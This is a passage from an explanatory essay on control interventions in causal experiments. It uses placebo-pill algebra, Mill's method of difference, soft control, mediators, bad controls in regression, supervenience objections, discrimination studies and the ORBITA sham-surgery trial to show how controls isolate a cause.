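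Goodman-Wilson describes a real experiment of this kind by Yuan, Karrison and colleagues in 1998. Each participant did the ice-water test four times, once each after a small, medium and large dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) and once after a sugar pill. Using the same people throughout helped meet the subject condition, and the researchers left enough time between tests that people would not get used to the cold or build up the drug in their bodies. To meet the similarity condition, they made the pills identical in size, shape and colour, and neither the participants nor the technician knew which was which. The sugar pill contained no acetaminophen, so it met the control-difference condition. The experiment did not need a separate test without a pill, because each person's result with the sugar pill included their ordinary tolerance.

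Goodman-Wilson says that comparing the painkiller with no pill at all satisfies the three conditions but is still not good enough, because it does not remove the placebo response. Both can be true because the conditions apply only to the variables in V. If V contains cooling, nerve delay and ordinary tolerance, the day without a pill is a satisfactory control. Once we add expectation to V, that control fails the similarity condition, because it does not change expectation as the painkiller does. A researcher can therefore meet all three conditions for her own list of variables and still get the wrong answer because the list is too short. To avoid this, she needs to include in V every variable that her intervention changes and that affects the outcome, except those that change only because X does. Otherwise, she needs a control so similar to the test procedure that it shares the side effects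 missing from her list.

### Mill's method of difference

Goodman-Wilson identifies subtraction with the Method of Difference, one of several methods for finding causes that the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *A System of Logic* in 1843. The method compares two instances that are alike except for one circumstance, which is present only in the first. If the phenomenon being studied also occurs only in the first, that circumstance is its cause, or an indispensable part of its cause.

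Mill's method requires comparing a patient who took the active pill with one who expects relief just as strongly but has none of the compound in her body. An untreated patient differs from the first in both the compound and the expectation, so comparing those two patients cannot show which made the difference. There may be no suitable comparison patient until the researcher creates one by giving somebody an inert pill, which is why the method uses a control intervention instead of leaving the comparison patient alone.

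Sometimes nobody can create the second instance. Mill's example is the influence of the earth on a pendulum. We cannot compare a pendulum near the earth with one free of the earth's influence, so, in Mill's words, "the negative instance, is wanting". The earth's presence whenever a pendulum swings does not establish its influence either, because the sun is always present too. The control-intervention method has a similar limit. It fails if the side effects cannot occur without the cause. In Cartwright's toaster, the lever and the rack always move together. Separating the lever's effects on some outcome from the rack's would require a control that moved the rack alone, which the intact toaster does not allow.

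Sometimes a suitable second instance arises without an intervention. Suppose a pharmacy sends out a batch of inert tablets by mistake. The people who take them expect relief as much as those who take the real tablets, so a researcher who learns of the mistake could compare the two groups. *Intervention and Experiment* examines studies of this general kind, in which researchers do not intervene, and concludes that interventionist experiments are not better evidence, other things being equal. This seems right for the pharmacy case, provided the mistake was unrelated to which patients were in the worst pain. A researcher who sets up the comparison herself has some control over how the two groups come to differ, so she relies less on luck.

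Mill begins his chapter on the "intermixture of effects" by explaining that he has so far assumed that every effect has a single cause and does not mix with other effects. Pain relief breaks both assumptions, because it can come from the compound, from expectation or from both at once. This is harmless if the contributions simply add up, since subtracting one leaves the other, but it matters more when the size of one contribution depends on the other.

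### When the cause and the side effect interact

Suppose that the compound works better in people who expect it to work. We can represent this by adding a term in which X multiplies S:

Y = 2X + 3S + XS

There are now four combinations of compound and expectation, with these amounts of relief:

| | Ordinary expectation (S = 0) | Raised expectation (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No compound (X = 0) | 0 | 3 |
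| Compound (X = 1) | 2 | 6 |

The active pill gives 6 and the inert pill gives 3, so the contrast is 3. But the same amount of compound adds only 2 in a patient whose expectation has not risen. The discrepancy does not mean that the control was a bad one, because all three conditions hold. If d is the coefficient of the interaction, which is 1 here, and S is the level of expectation that the two interventions share, the contrast is

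Y_T − Y_C = (a + dS)(X_T − X_C).

The side effect no longer contributes anything of its own, but it still influences how much the compound contributes. The method therefore identifies the effect of the cause in the presence of the side effects.

Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. They differ because the compound and expectation together produce one unit of relief that neither would produce alone. If we start with expectation and then add the compound, we attribute 3 units to expectation and 3 to the compound. If we start with the compound, we attribute 2 units to it and 4 to expectation. A doctor whose patients will know they are taking a painkiller should care about the compound's 3-unit effect. An anaesthetist who plans to add the compound to a drip without mentioning it should care about the 2-unit effect, which the comparison between the pills does not reveal.

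Dong holds that an intervention is well-defined only if the effect the researcher wants to find is itself well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to find it. By this standard, when the compound and expectation interact, "the effect of the compound" is incomplete until the researcher specifies the level of expectation. The pair of pills is a suitable way to find the compound's effect under raised expectation only.

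An interaction can also hide an effect completely. Suppose there is a limit to how much relief a person can feel, and expectation alone is enough to reach it:

Y = 2X + 3S − 2XS

Both pills now give 3 units of relief, so the contrast is zero, even though the compound would give 2 units to a patient who expected no relief. A contrast of zero therefore shows only that the compound makes no difference at the level of expectation the pills produce. A nonzero contrast is enough to show that the compound is a cause of relief, because on Woodward's account X is a cause of Y if changing X alone would change Y for at least some values of the other variables.

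### When a side effect changes a causal relation

Measuring a side effect and adjusting for it does not work when the intervention has changed one of the equations. In the earlier example, patients receive a compound in a sedative solution, and the solution reduces the effect of expectation. A control intervention can still isolate the compound's effect if it changes the equation in the same way.

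Suppose the patients are in hospital and already expect relief, so S = 1 throughout. Before the injection, the coefficient of expectation is 3, so relief is 3. The sedative lowers the coefficient to 1. After the injection, patients get 2 units of relief from the compound and 1 from expectation, which is still 3 in total. A researcher who compared relief before and after would see no change and might conclude that the compound was useless.

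If she injects other patients with the sedative solution alone, their relief falls from 3 to 1. The contrast between the groups is 3 − 1 = 2, which is the correct contribution of the compound. She does not need to know that the sedative changed the role of expectation, or by how much. The similarity condition has to cover such changes as well as changes in variables, so that both groups obey the same equation after their injections. Including drowsiness in V is one way to bring this under Goodman-Wilson's definition, since the control must then make patients exactly as drowsy as the test does.

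This works because the sedative changed the coefficient of expectation and left the compound's coefficient alone. If the sedative also changes the compound's coefficient, from a to a′, the contrast becomes a′(X_T − X_C), which is the compound's effect in sedated patients. That effect could be positive even if the compound did nothing in awake patients, or zero even if it worked well in them. The researcher can still conclude whether the compound relieves pain in sedated patients, but to extend the conclusion to others, she needs a separate reason to think that sedation does not alter how the compound works. She might repeat the experiment with a different solution that causes no drowsiness, together with its own control. If both contrasts came out at 2, the compound's effect would be unlikely to depend much on the sedative.

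It also matters which part of the test intervention changed the relation. If the compound rather than the solution had made expectation less effective, the control would rightly not reproduce that change. The change would be part of the compound's effect, so the contrast should include it.

### Soft control

The phrase "control intervention" has a different meaning in discussions of Woodward's theory. Woodward defines a direct cause by imagining that we change X while holding every other variable in the model fixed. In *Intervening on time derivatives*, Friend (2021) uses "testing intervention" for the intervention that changes X and "control interventions" for those that hold the other variables fixed. In the example of birth control pills and thrombosis, giving the pills would be the testing intervention and preventing any change in pregnancy would be a control intervention.

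A control intervention in Friend's sense acts on the same subject at the same time as the testing intervention and stops other variables from changing. An inert pill is given to a separate subject, or on a separate occasion, and lets expectation rise so that the researcher can subtract the result. The two kinds of control also differ in whether they hold mediators fixed. To test whether the compound has a direct effect that does not depend on inflammation, a researcher following Woodward's definition would hold inflammation fixed. A trial with an inert pill measures the compound's total effect, so it should let inflammation respond to the compound in the group that receives it.

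Friend argues that Woodward's conditions are too strict about how a researcher may hold the other variables fixed. In an example he takes from Woodward and Pearl, doctors want to know whether vitamin E helps a baby in an incubator who is at risk of an eye disease. To inject it, they have to open the incubator, which changes the air pressure and the oxygen supply. These changes also affect the baby's health. A colleague could compensate by briefly adding pressure and oxygen to the room at the moment of the injection.

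This is a sensible experiment, but it breaks Woodward's rules. Opening the incubator still affects the air around the baby, so the testing intervention can affect the baby's health other than through the vitamin. The two doctors must also coordinate. If one signals to the other, the injection also influences the baby's health through the colleague's action. If both act on a signal from a clock, their interventions are correlated, but Woodward requires each intervention to be independent of other causes of the outcome.

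Better equipment might avoid the problem in the incubator, but Friend's other main example shows that some dependence is unavoidable. A device's reading depends on both the speed and the distance of an approaching car. To test the influence of speed, the driver presses harder on the accelerator, but the car will then be closer when the device takes its reading. To keep the distance the same, she has to start farther back. If she works out the starting point from the pressure on the pedal, the control depends on the test. If she works out the pressure from the starting point, the test depends on the control. If she rolls a die to choose among matched pairs of the two, both depend on the roll.

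Friend considers whether the driver could choose the two independently and hope they happened to match. He doubts that this would count as control, since the slightest change in one would spoil the match, and nobody would design an experiment that way. Leaving distance out of the model instead would make pressing the accelerator count as an intervention on distance as well as on speed. With an ordinary speed gun, which responds only to speed, this would lead to the false conclusion that distance affects the reading.

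His own solution is to relax Woodward's conditions. A set of interventions may include extra routes to the outcome, and the interventions may depend on each other, as long as changes occur only along routes that start from the variable under test. In the incubator, two influences on the air around the baby cancel out, so any change in the baby's health must come from the vitamin. This kind of control resembles a soft intervention because it adds to the existing causes of a variable without removing them. *Soft control* (Friend 2024) argues that such controls are also needed to make some experiments more practical, to make others physically possible, and to allow others to provide evidence about causes within a mechanism.

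In the pill example, soft control would cancel the rise in expectation instead of reproducing it in someone else. The researcher might give the active pill while saying something just discouraging enough about it to bring the patient's expectation back to its ordinary level. If relief is Y = 2X + 3S + XS, this patient would get 2 units, whereas the comparison with an inert pill gives 3. The results differ because soft control measures the compound's effect at the ordinary level of expectation, while the comparison with an inert pill measures it with expectation raised.

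Soft control is more demanding in one respect. The researcher has to measure expectation and adjust her remarks until the two influences balance, and she can cancel only the side effects she knows about. With the control-intervention method, she has to make the side effects equal in the two conditions, which she can do without measuring them if the procedures are similar enough. But soft control requires a second subject, or a second occasion on which the first subject may have changed, only to find out what the outcome would have been without either intervention.

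A machine can sometimes do the balancing. Goodman-Wilson describes the voltage clamp, which the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to study how nerve cells fire. They wanted to set the voltage across the cell's membrane and measure the resulting flow of ions. But ions carry charge, so their movement changes the voltage, which in turn changes the flow. The clamp continuously monitors the voltage and passes an electric current that exactly opposes the current of ions. The ions still move and still tend to change the voltage, so the clamp fits the description of soft control.

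The clamp is also a control system like Kennaway's thermostat, in which the furnace's output mirrored the candle's heat. Hodgkin and Huxley used this mirroring to find the ionic current, by measuring the current the clamp had to supply and reversing its sign.

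## Controlling too little and controlling too much

Real controls seldom meet the three conditions exactly, and the size and direction of the resulting error depend on which condition fails. In the earlier example, where relief was

Y = 2X + 3S,

the active pill raised both X and S by one unit and gave 5 units of relief. A well-matched inert pill gave 3, leaving the correct contrast of 2.

### What faulty controls do to the answer

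Suppose the inert pill looks less impressive than the active one and raises expectation only to 0.4. It gives 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 units of relief, so the contrast is 3.8. The researcher has controlled too little, because the inert pill raises expectation 0.6 units less than the active one does. She therefore attributes to the compound 1.8 units of relief that expectation produced.

Suppose the control pill looks right, but a mistake at the factory left half the active dose in it. It gives 1 unit of relief through the compound and 3 through expectation, so the contrast is 5 − 4 = 1. This time she has controlled too much, because she subtracted half of the compound's effect along with the effect of expectation.

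A missing side effect causes the same error whether or not the compound works. Even if the compound did nothing, the unimpressive pill would produce a contrast of 1.8, which is a false positive. Leftover compound in the control shrinks the contrast in proportion. It can make a real effect look small, or hide it completely if the control contains the full dose, but it cannot create a false effect.

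She cannot tell from the contrast alone which mistake she has made. Suppose the inert pill raises expectation as much as the active one does, but the active pill has a coating that upsets the stomach and takes away 1 unit of relief. The active pill now gives 4 units and the inert pill 3, so the contrast is 1, as it was with the half-dose pill, although here she has controlled too little. Two faults can also cancel. A half-dose pill that raises expectation only two-thirds as much as the active pill gives 1 + 2 = 3 units of relief, and so the correct contrast by luck.

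The subject condition can fail because time passes. If a patient takes the inert pill on Monday and the active pill on Tuesday, and her pain eases by 1 unit overnight for reasons unrelated to the pills, she will report 6 units of relief on Tuesday and the contrast will be 3 instead of 2. The philosopher Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, distinguishes two ways of avoiding this. When one subject serves as both test and control, the other causes of the outcome must stay constant, so this design suits chronic, stable conditions. It cannot show that a treatment cured somebody's flu, because people recover from flu anyway. A lack of improvement doesn't show that a treatment failed either, since the treatment may have stopped the patient from getting worse. When two similar subjects go through the experiment side by side, the other causes may change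 as long as they change equally in both. If both patients' pain eases by 1 unit for unrelated reasons, they report 6 and 4 units of relief, and the contrast is still 2.

### Fixing a mediator

A researcher can also control too much by interfering with the route through which the cause acts. Suppose the compound relieves pain only by reducing inflammation. If M is the reduction in inflammation, then

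M = X
Y = 2M + 3S.

The total effect of the compound is still 2. But suppose she regards inflammation as another nuisance variable and gives both groups a second drug that holds it at the same level, m. Relief is then 2m + 3 with either pill, so the contrast is 0.

If she concludes that the compound does not relieve pain, she is wrong, because nothing holds inflammation fixed in ordinary patients. The contrast of 0 is the right answer if she wanted to know whether the compound relieves pain other than through inflammation, since it measures the direct effect, which is the effect by routes that avoid the mediator. If the equation had been Y = 0.5X + 1.5M + 3S, the total effect would still have been 2, but the contrast with inflammation fixed would have been 0.5.

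Sometimes the direct effect is the one that matters in practice. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, imagine a city with a successful programme for preventing childhood injuries. It works partly by teaching parents to set their water heaters to a safe temperature, which prevents burns. The city then limits water heaters to 120°F by law and sends technicians to adjust them. To decide whether to keep the programme, the city needs to know the programme's effect when the water is already at a safe temperature, because the old total effect includes the prevention of burns that the law now prevents anyway.

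Nguyen and colleagues call this a controlled direct effect, because the intervention sets the mediator to one chosen level for everybody. The size of the effect can depend on that level. If relief were Y = XM + 3S, the compound's direct effect would be 0 with M held at 0, and 1 with M held at 1. So subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect does not always give the part that went through the mediator.

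To divide up the total effect, we have to imagine a case that no experimenter could arrange. In another of their examples, a student called Bo would score 4 for college readiness without a preparatory course and 9 with it. If he took the course but his self-awareness stayed where it would have been without the course, he would score 7. So 3 of the 5 points come directly from the course and 2 come through self-awareness. An experimenter couldn't hold Bo's self-awareness at that level, because once he has taken the course, nobody can observe how self-aware he would have been without it.

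A control can interfere with a mediator even if it contains none of the compound. Suppose the comparison pill contains an existing drug that reduces inflammation just as much. The contrast is 0 again. This control doesn't change X, but it fails the similarity condition because it changes something besides the side effects. A blood test for the compound would not detect this. The comparison is useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the compound works better than the existing drug, but it cannot show whether the compound works.

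### Good and bad controls in statistics

Statisticians also use the word "control", but usually for a variable that an analyst adds to a regression to compare people who are alike in that respect. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2024) discusses the "bad control" problem, in which adding a variable moves the regression coefficient away from the effect it is supposed to represent. The paper uses causal graphs to work out which variables do this.

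In an observational study of the pill, initial pain severity would be a good control because it is a confounder. Inflammation would be a bad control for estimating the total effect. A variable that both the cause and the outcome affect is also a bad control.

Suppose the compound has no effect on pain but makes people sleepy. Half the patients have mild pain and score 4 for comfort at bedtime, while the other half have severe pain and score 0. A coin flip decides who gets the compound, so the treated and untreated groups both average 2 and the contrast is correctly 0. All the treated patients then sleep well, but only the untreated patients with mild pain do. If the researcher adjusts for sleep by comparing only the patients who slept well, the treated patients still average 2 but the untreated patients average 4, so the compound appears to reduce comfort by 2 points.

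A control intervention could make the groups sleep equally well without this error. If she gives the comparison group a different sleeping drug that also has no effect on pain, everyone sleeps well, both groups average 2, and the contrast is 0. This works because a coin flip had already made the groups alike before the drugs equalized their sleep. Adjusting for sleep instead selects patients who happen to have slept equally well, and they may differ in other ways.

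This difference also affects attempts to measure a direct effect. Comparing patients who turned out to have the same inflammation differs from holding everyone's inflammation at one level, because a patient whose inflammation fell without the compound may have had a milder injury, which would also have left her in less pain. Nguyen and colleagues explain that estimating a direct effect from such a comparison requires assuming that the analyst has measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Randomising who gets the pill does not make that assumption true.

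Adjustment still has uses that a control intervention lacks. An analyst can adjust for a patient's age after the trial is over, although no intervention can change it. But advice about which variables to put in a regression does not automatically apply to designing a control.

### Checking a control

The most direct check is to measure the supposed cause in both conditions. If the compound is in the blood of patients who took the control pill, the researcher has controlled too much. If it isn't in the blood of those who took the active pill, perhaps because the pill passed through undissolved, a contrast of 0 is no evidence that the compound is ineffective.

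She should also measure the side effects in both conditions, and the timing matters. If she asks patients about their expectations immediately after they swallow the pill, any difference must come from the pills' appearance, taste or presentation. If she asks an hour later, patients who took the active pill may be more hopeful because they have noticed the compound starting to work. That difference is an effect of the compound, so a control designed to remove it would subtract part of what she wants to measure.

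A control can be flawed even when the measurements are equal, because the experimenter may have overlooked a side effect or the intervention may have changed a causal relation, as the sedative solution did when it reduced the effect of expectation. Laboratories therefore copy the whole procedure in the control. Baetu describes how cells that will not receive a virus still go through pipetting, mixing, centrifuging and incubating.

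Several controls with different faults may be convincing together even when no single one is. Baetu cites a 2005 study in which deCharms, Maeda and colleagues trained people to control activity in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region associated with pain, while watching a live measure of it from a scanner. When people deliberately raised or lowered the activity, their perception of pain from a hot stimulus changed too. The result might have come from practice, from concentrating on a display, or from believing that the technology worked. So the researchers gave other people similar training without the scanner information, with information from a different brain region, or with a recording of someone else's brain. None of these produced the effect. Training without the scanner information leaves out whatever the display contributes, but the people given the recording had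 a display, and those given the signal from another region had one that responded to their own brains. A rival explanation would therefore have to appeal to something absent from all three controls.

Faulty controls can sometimes bound the size of an effect. The table shows the results of several control pills when relief is Y = 2X + 3S and the active pill gives 5 units of relief.

| Control pill | X | S | Relief | Contrast |
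|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert, fully convincing | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Inert, fairly convincing | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Inert, unconvincing | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Half dose, fully convincing | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Half dose, unconvincing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Suppose the researcher's only controls are the unconvincing inert pill and the convincing half-dose pill. If she knows that expectation can only help, the inert pill gives her an upper limit of 3.8 on the true effect. If she also knows that the half-dose pill matches the active one in every side effect, and that the compound does not make pain worse, the half-dose pill gives her a lower limit of 1. The true effect therefore lies between 1 and 3.8.

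This works only if the direction of each control's error is known. The two imperfect inert pills give contrasts of 2.9 and 3.8, which do not enclose the true value because both controls err in the same direction. The unconvincing half-dose pill controls too much and too little at once, so its contrast of 2.8 is not a lower limit. If some missing side effects relieve pain and others worsen it, she may not know the direction of the error even for an inert pill. If there are interactions, controls that produce different levels of expectation may also give contrasts that measure different effects of the compound.

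With good measurements, she may be able to estimate the effect itself and not only set limits on it. As expectation in the control rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the contrast falls from 3.8 to 2.9, or 3 units of relief for each unit of expectation. If the relation is a straight line, raising expectation by the remaining 0.3 would bring the contrast down to the correct value of 2. She could learn this from two inert pills, neither of them fully convincing.

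### When two conditions conflict

None of these remedies works if, as with the lever and rack of Cartwright's toaster, the side effect cannot occur without the cause. Suppose that S always equals X, whatever anyone does. A control that reproduces the side effect then changes the cause by the same amount, and one that leaves the cause alone lacks the side effect. The contrast is always

Y_T − Y_C = (a + b)(X_T − X_C),

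so no control can reveal more than the sum of the two coefficients, which is 5 in the example. The experiment would look the same if the cause contributed all of it or none.

Many philosophers hold that the mind supervenes on the brain, meaning that a mental state cannot change unless something in the brain changes too. In 2009 the philosopher Michael Baumgartner argued that this creates a problem for Woodward's theory of causation, and Baetu sets out the argument. To test whether fear makes people run, we would have to change the fear while holding fixed everything else that affects running, including the brain state on which the fear supervenes. If the mind supervenes on the brain, this is impossible, because anything that changes the fear also changes the brain state, which might cause the running by itself. Every intervention on a mental state would therefore be ham-fisted, and no control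 could fix this, because the control would have to produce the same brain state without the fear.

Woodward replied in 2015 that we should not have to hold a mental state's physical basis fixed to test whether the mental state has effects. In his analogy, total cholesterol is defined as HDL plus LDL, so nobody can change LDL while holding both HDL and the total fixed. It would be absurd to conclude from this that LDL has no effect on heart disease. The mistake is to hold fixed a variable that is tied to the cause by definition, and Woodward thinks it is equally mistaken to hold the physical basis fixed. His revised conditions allow an intervention on a mental state to change its basis as well, and they do not count the basis as a confounder.

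Baetu objects that calling a confounder harmless does not make it harmless. If fear and its physical basis both changed, we cannot tell from the experiment which of them mattered, and we would need independent evidence of how they are related. He also rejects the analogy with total cholesterol. People can define total cholesterol however they like, so the definition implies nothing about the body. If the equation instead means that all the cholesterol in the blood takes one of these two forms, it is an empirical claim. Any tendency of one form to rise as the other falls is then due to metabolism, which researchers can alter.

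Baetu instead proposes comparing similar groups side by side, without holding other variables fixed. A researcher could lower LDL in one group and let HDL and total cholesterol vary. This removes the need for a fixed background, but an intervention on a mental state would still change its physical basis in the test group and not in the control group. Baetu accepts this. He attributes the remaining difficulty to ignorance about what psychological variables refer to, and thinks only further research can resolve it.

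He illustrates the point with a 1997 pain study by Rainville, Duncan and colleagues. Hypnotic suggestion made a painful stimulus feel more or less unpleasant without changing how intense it felt. It also changed activity in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the somatosensory cortex. Hypnosis without the suggestion did not have these effects, so it served as a control for being hypnotised. But no control separated the unpleasantness from the brain activity, and the researchers did not claim that either caused the other. They concluded only that the anterior cingulate cortex encodes how unpleasant pain is.

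Woodward seems right that we cannot require an impossible control before calling something a cause. But we cannot use his revised conditions to work out how much a mental state contributes to an effect and how much its basis does. If the two are one thing under two descriptions, there are no separate contributions to measure, and if they are separate causes that always change together, no experiment of this kind could measure them separately. In either case, the experiment can still show that changing someone's fear, together with whatever realises it in the brain, changes what they do, and that may be enough for a therapist.

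### Finding the parts of a mechanism

Neuroscientists meet the same difficulty when they ask which parts of the brain make up the mechanism for some ability. In 2007 Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism if surgically changing the part changes the whole activity, and surgically changing the whole activity changes the part. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, argue that the second kind of surgery cannot exist. Their argument runs as follows:

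1. The whole activity supervenes on its parts, so whatever changes the whole also changes at least one part.
2. The two changes happen at the same moment, and a cause must come before its effect, so the change in the whole does not cause the change in the part.
3. The intervention must therefore affect the whole and the part by separate routes, which makes it ham-fisted.

Woodward's exemption does not solve the problem with Craver's definition. The exemption permits an intervention to change the whole and a part together only if the whole supervenes on that part, and the neuroscientist is still trying to find out whether it does.

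Baumgartner and colleagues suggest requiring interventions to be surgical within each level instead of between levels. An intervention is horizontally surgical if it directly targets exactly one variable on each level where it acts and those variables change simultaneously. Their example is an amplifier in which two transistors boost a signal in turn. The overall gain depends on both transistors, whereas the heat sinks that cool them are parts of the device but do not contribute to the gain. Suppose an engineer changes the overall gain, and the only part she changes is the first transistor. Every change in the whole must involve a change in some part that constitutes it, so the first transistor must be one of those parts. This reasoning depends on her not having overlooked a change in another part, which is much easier to ensure in an amplifier than in a brain.

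Craver and his colleagues revised the original account in 2021. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, describe and criticise the result, which Craver's group calls "matched interlevel experiments". It treats the whole activity as a relation between an input and an output, so changing the whole simply means setting the input. A part belongs to the mechanism if all of these hold:

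- When researchers supply the input but suppress the part, the output changes or disappears.
- When they stimulate the part, the output occurs.
- When they supply the input and the output follows, they find the part active.
- The activity they suppress or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity they find in the normal case, and its strength falls in an overlapping range.

The last requirement guards against one kind of ham-fisted experiment. A researcher who stimulates a part far beyond its normal range may produce the output in a way unrelated to how the system usually works.

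Passing these tests is sufficient but not necessary for a part to belong to the mechanism. Removing one kidney may not disturb the regulation of the blood, because the other compensates, yet both kidneys take part in it. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, matters to cycling, but nobody can stimulate it to make the bicycle move. Baumgartner and Casini complain that the method never shows that a part does not belong. They also argue that the method abandons Craver's original aim of explaining constitution as something different from causation, since it looks for events that lie causally between the input and the output. They add that "causally between" is unclear, and that none of the three meanings they consider fits the proposed experiments.

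These objections matter most for a theory of what constitution is. An experimenter who wants to know how an input produces an output is looking for mediators, and the proposal gives her a reasonable way to find them. It avoids the conflict between the conditions because the input comes before the parts become active, so she can vary the input and the parts separately. But it doesn't show how to separate a whole from parts that change at the same moment.

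### Discrimination

Whether variables can be changed independently also matters in disputes about discrimination. In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more interview calls than those with Black-sounding names. The résumé with the other name is the control because it lists the same education and work history. The usual conclusion is that race caused the difference.

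*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) examines an objection by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann. They argue that if race is socially constructed, then features such as names, schools and neighbourhoods partly make up what race is, rather than merely being associated with it. Nobody can then change race while holding all of these features fixed, so race violates modularity and cannot appear as a cause in the same model as the things that constitute it. Even an unchanged line on a résumé may take on a different meaning when the name changes. An employer may view a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, differently under the name Greg than under the name Jamal.

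Some researchers reply that the experiment manipulates the perception of race, or a signal of it, instead of race itself. Mossé and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because perceptions of race are bound up with perceptions of names and schools, just as race is with names and schools themselves. Treating every such feature as a mere signal also implies that race itself consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

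Their solution uses two models at different levels of detail, which they explain with a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model contains exact shades such as crimson and cyan, and the other contains only broad colours such as red and blue. A rule assigns each shade to a colour. The broad model is a good abstraction if changing the shade and then translating the result into broad terms gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. Modularity has to hold within each model but not between them, so it would be a mistake to put crimson and red in one model and try to change them separately.

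Race can also be treated as a high-level variable that summarises many lower-level features. Changing the name on a résumé then counts as a way of changing race, just as replacing crimson with cyan is a way of replacing red with blue. This answers the formal objection, provided that different ways of changing race have similar effects, which they may not. Replacing "Harvard" with "Howard" also changes the race an employer is likely to infer, but it could affect the number of calls differently from replacing "Greg" with "Jamal". Mossé and colleagues regard this as largely an empirical question, though they think deciding how much variation to tolerate is partly a moral one.

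Researchers still have to decide what the control should hold fixed. Suppose they test for sex discrimination by sending a man and a woman to job interviews with equivalent résumés and answers, both wearing makeup and skirts. If norms about clothing are part of what gender is, the researchers have controlled too much, because they have held fixed part of the cause they meant to test. They could instead let each applicant dress conventionally, but someone who regards clothing as a separate influence on employers would then say they had controlled too little.

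The United States Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, which concerned a man who was fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and concluded that his sex made a difference. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would have been fired too, and concluded that it did not. Neither side could have held everything else fixed, because changing the employee's sex must change either the sex he is attracted to or whether the attraction is same-sex, just as changing LDL must change either HDL or the total. Which comparison is right depends on what the law against discrimination is meant to protect, so more data about the employer could not settle it.

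The résumé study is in a stronger position because it found a difference. Employers treated otherwise identical applications differently when the names changed, and that finding holds regardless of what else counts as part of race. Finding no difference would have been harder to interpret. The matched résumés hold schools and work history fixed, so employers could treat the two names alike and still discriminate through those features.

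## Control interventions in experiments on people

The subject condition requires the two subjects to be alike in everything that affects the outcome. Bertrand and Mullainathan could meet it by sending out two copies of a résumé that differed only in the name at the top. Medical researchers cannot copy a patient, so they usually meet it by assigning people to the two interventions at random.

### Random assignment

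When a researcher compares the average outcomes of two groups, the contrast is

a(X_T − X_C) + b(S_T − S_C) + (ū_T − ū_C),

where ū is a group's average of everything else that affects the outcome. A coin toss has no connection with anyone's u, so the last term is zero on average over all the ways the coins could have fallen. In a single trial it typically differs from zero by about σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of u among people and n is the number in each group. Four times as many people would halve it. Particular traits can still end up unbalanced. In one of the heart trials described below, 26 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the other had diabetes that did not require insulin. A confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, allows for accidents of this kind.

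Random assignment does not reduce the middle term, S_T − S_C. It determines who receives the treatment, but those same people also receive whatever comes with the treatment, so the term is as large as it would have been if a doctor had chosen the groups.

To make the side effects equal, researchers usually blind the trial, keeping people from knowing which intervention they received. Blinding alone equalises only what depends on that knowledge. Braithwaite, Walters and colleagues (2018) therefore claim too much for it in *Effectiveness and adequacy of blinding in the moderation of pain outcomes* when they describe it as "equalising all factors between groups except for the proposed mechanism of action". If the treatment involves a sedative and the control does not, the groups will differ in sedation whatever they believe, so the control also has to reproduce the physical procedure.

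### A sham operation for angina

Angina is chest pain that usually comes on with exertion, when a narrowed coronary artery cannot supply the heart muscle with enough blood. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a cardiologist passes a thin tube from an artery in the wrist or groin to the heart, widens the narrow stretch with a balloon, and props it open with a small mesh tube called a stent. For decades, the evidence that PCI relieves angina came from trials in which patients knew whether they had received it.

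*Percutaneous coronary intervention in stable angina (ORBITA)* (Al-Lamee, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reported the first trial that compared PCI with a sham procedure. After spending six weeks adjusting patients' medicines, the researchers randomly assigned 200 people with one severely narrowed artery, 105 to PCI and 95 to the sham. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *Objective Randomized Blinded Investigation With Optimal Medical Therapy of Angioplasty* (2017), every patient wore headphones playing music and had a wire in the artery to measure pressure. Patients in the control group then lay sedated for at least 15 minutes before the doctors withdrew the tubes without treating the narrowing.

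Six weeks later, patients who had received PCI could exercise on a treadmill for 28.4 seconds longer than before, and those who had received the sham for 11.8 seconds longer. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 16.6-second difference ran from −8.9 to 42.0 seconds, so the trial did not establish any benefit in exercise time, its main outcome.

The stents improved the blood supply. In the treated patients, the pressure beyond the narrowing rose from a median of 72 per cent of the upstream pressure to 90 per cent. Scans of the heart under stress also improved more after PCI than after the sham. The control-difference condition therefore held for nearly everybody. The exceptions were four patients in the sham group who needed PCI to treat complications caused by the pressure wire. The researchers still counted them in their randomly assigned group. If all four got the full benefit of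 PCI, the contrast would be about 4 per cent too small (4 out of 95), a minor case of controlling too much. Moving them to the other group would have been worse, because the groups would no longer have been random.

The similarity condition is harder to meet with surgery than with pills. *Feasibility of surgical randomised controlled trials with a placebo arm*, a review of 63 trials, describes surgeons who gave patients goggles, imitated the noise of the equipment, or opened a container of a strong-smelling substance so that the smell would be the same. Some made the sham last as long as the real operation, while others shortened it because they thought this was more ethical, although it made the sham less similar.

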